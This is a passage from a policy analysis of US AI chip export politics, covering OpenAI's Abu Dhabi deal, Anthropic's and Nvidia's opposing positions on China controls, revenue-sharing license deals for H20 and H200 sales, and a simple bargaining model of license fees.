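OpenAI gained a large site from the Abu Dhabi deal, but the administration did not need OpenAI in particular. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Elon Musk, then a White House adviser, warned G42 that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included xAI. The deal went ahead without xAI, even though Musk had more personal access to the president than any other head of an AI company.

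Private money is another possible explanation for the UAE's success. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that an Emirati state-backed fund had used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by a Trump family company during the chip talks. The *Times* found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in exchange for the other, and the White House denied any connection.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on China

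In April 2025 Anthropic proposed making the Diffusion Rule stricter by lowering the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a license. It also proposed giving the Commerce Department more money to catch smugglers, and wrote that some had hidden chips in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". In January 2026 Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

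Tighter controls would help Anthropic by holding back Chinese developers, so its position is partly self-interested. But it also carried a risk, because Anthropic runs many of its models on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Amodei made the North Korea comparison two months later.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls had failed because they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and cost Nvidia a market he valued at $50 billion a year. He courted Trump in person, with mixed results. On April 14, 2025, Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States. The next day it disclosed that the government now required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result.

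In July the administration reversed itself and promised the licenses. In August Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25% share.

Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export license applications. In January 2026 the administration found another way to collect money. It would require chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers to pass through the United States for testing, and charge a 25% tariff when they entered. The government may have earned little from either deal, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors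 that it still had made no revenue from selling the H200 in China.

Nvidia also won in Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers serve American buyers before selling to China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final act.

### The leverage of a chip supplier

Nvidia matters to the government because nearly every American developer trains or runs models on its processors, and because officials want other countries to build on American technology. If Nvidia stopped selling to China, no agency would lose a tool its staff use every day, and the company could not plausibly threaten to stop selling in the United States, where it earns most of its revenue.

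A strong rival weakens a frontier developer's position with an agency, but a strong Chinese rival helps Nvidia's argument for selling to China. If Huawei's chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's, banning Nvidia's exports to China would do little to slow Chinese developers and would cost an American company sales. The further behind Huawei's chips were, the more the ban would accomplish and the weaker Nvidia's case would be.

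The government had its own reasons to allow the chip sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that resuming H20 sales was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American factories were struggling to get from China. By that account, Nvidia benefited from licenses that were granted because of China's leverage. Lutnick also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which is close to Huang's argument.

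The size of the payment for an export license might reveal whether officials think the sale harms or helps the country. Suppose a chip maker could sell chips in China for 100 that cost it 40 to make. It can't sell any without a license, so the license is worth 60 to it. Suppose also that the company and the government split the gains equally. If officials don't care whether the sale happens, the government gets 30. If they think the sale does the country 20 of harm, the payment rises to 40, which leaves each side 20 better off. If they think it does the country 30 of good, the payment falls to 15, and each side gains 45.

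A 15% fee is therefore about what one would expect if officials already wanted the sale, though they may also have bargained badly or not calculated at all. The higher rate for the H200 is consistent with officials being less eager to allow the sale of a more powerful chip.

### Favors with a price

Of these episodes, only the chip deals show the government clearly taking something in return for a favor.

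| | Did officials need the company? | Did it make its cooperation conditional? | Did it get what it asked for? | Would the government have acted anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power requests | They wanted data centers, whoever built them | No | Faster connections and permits, but no sign of the tax credit | Mostly yes; much of it was already policy |
| Friar's "backstop" | No, according to Sacks | No | No | It did not act |
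| OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi | Another developer could have taken its place | No public sign of it | Yes, though the first chip licenses were small | Probably, for the campus as a whole |
| Nvidia's sales to China | Yes, as a supplier of chips | No | Yes, for a share of the revenue | Possibly, because of the trade talks |

Seven technology companies gave the president a pledge on electricity that he could not enforce, and it mostly committed them to costs that states were already starting to impose. The UAE paid for its chips with investment in the United States, and Nvidia agreed to pay in cash. In both chip deals, the U.S. government controlled the export license and set a price, which the party that needed the license accepted. This is the opposite of a company using its leverage to win a favor. The frontier developers had even less control over export policy. Anthropic asked for tighter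 limits on chips, but the government loosened them and, in June 2026, placed export controls on Anthropic's own models.

Paying the government for the favor doesn't remove the objection to it, because the chips are just as useful to a Chinese military laboratory. A government that earns 25% of every sale also has a reason to approve more sales. As with the waiver in the earlier bargaining example, the public can end up bearing most of the harm if officials count the income and overlook part of the risk.
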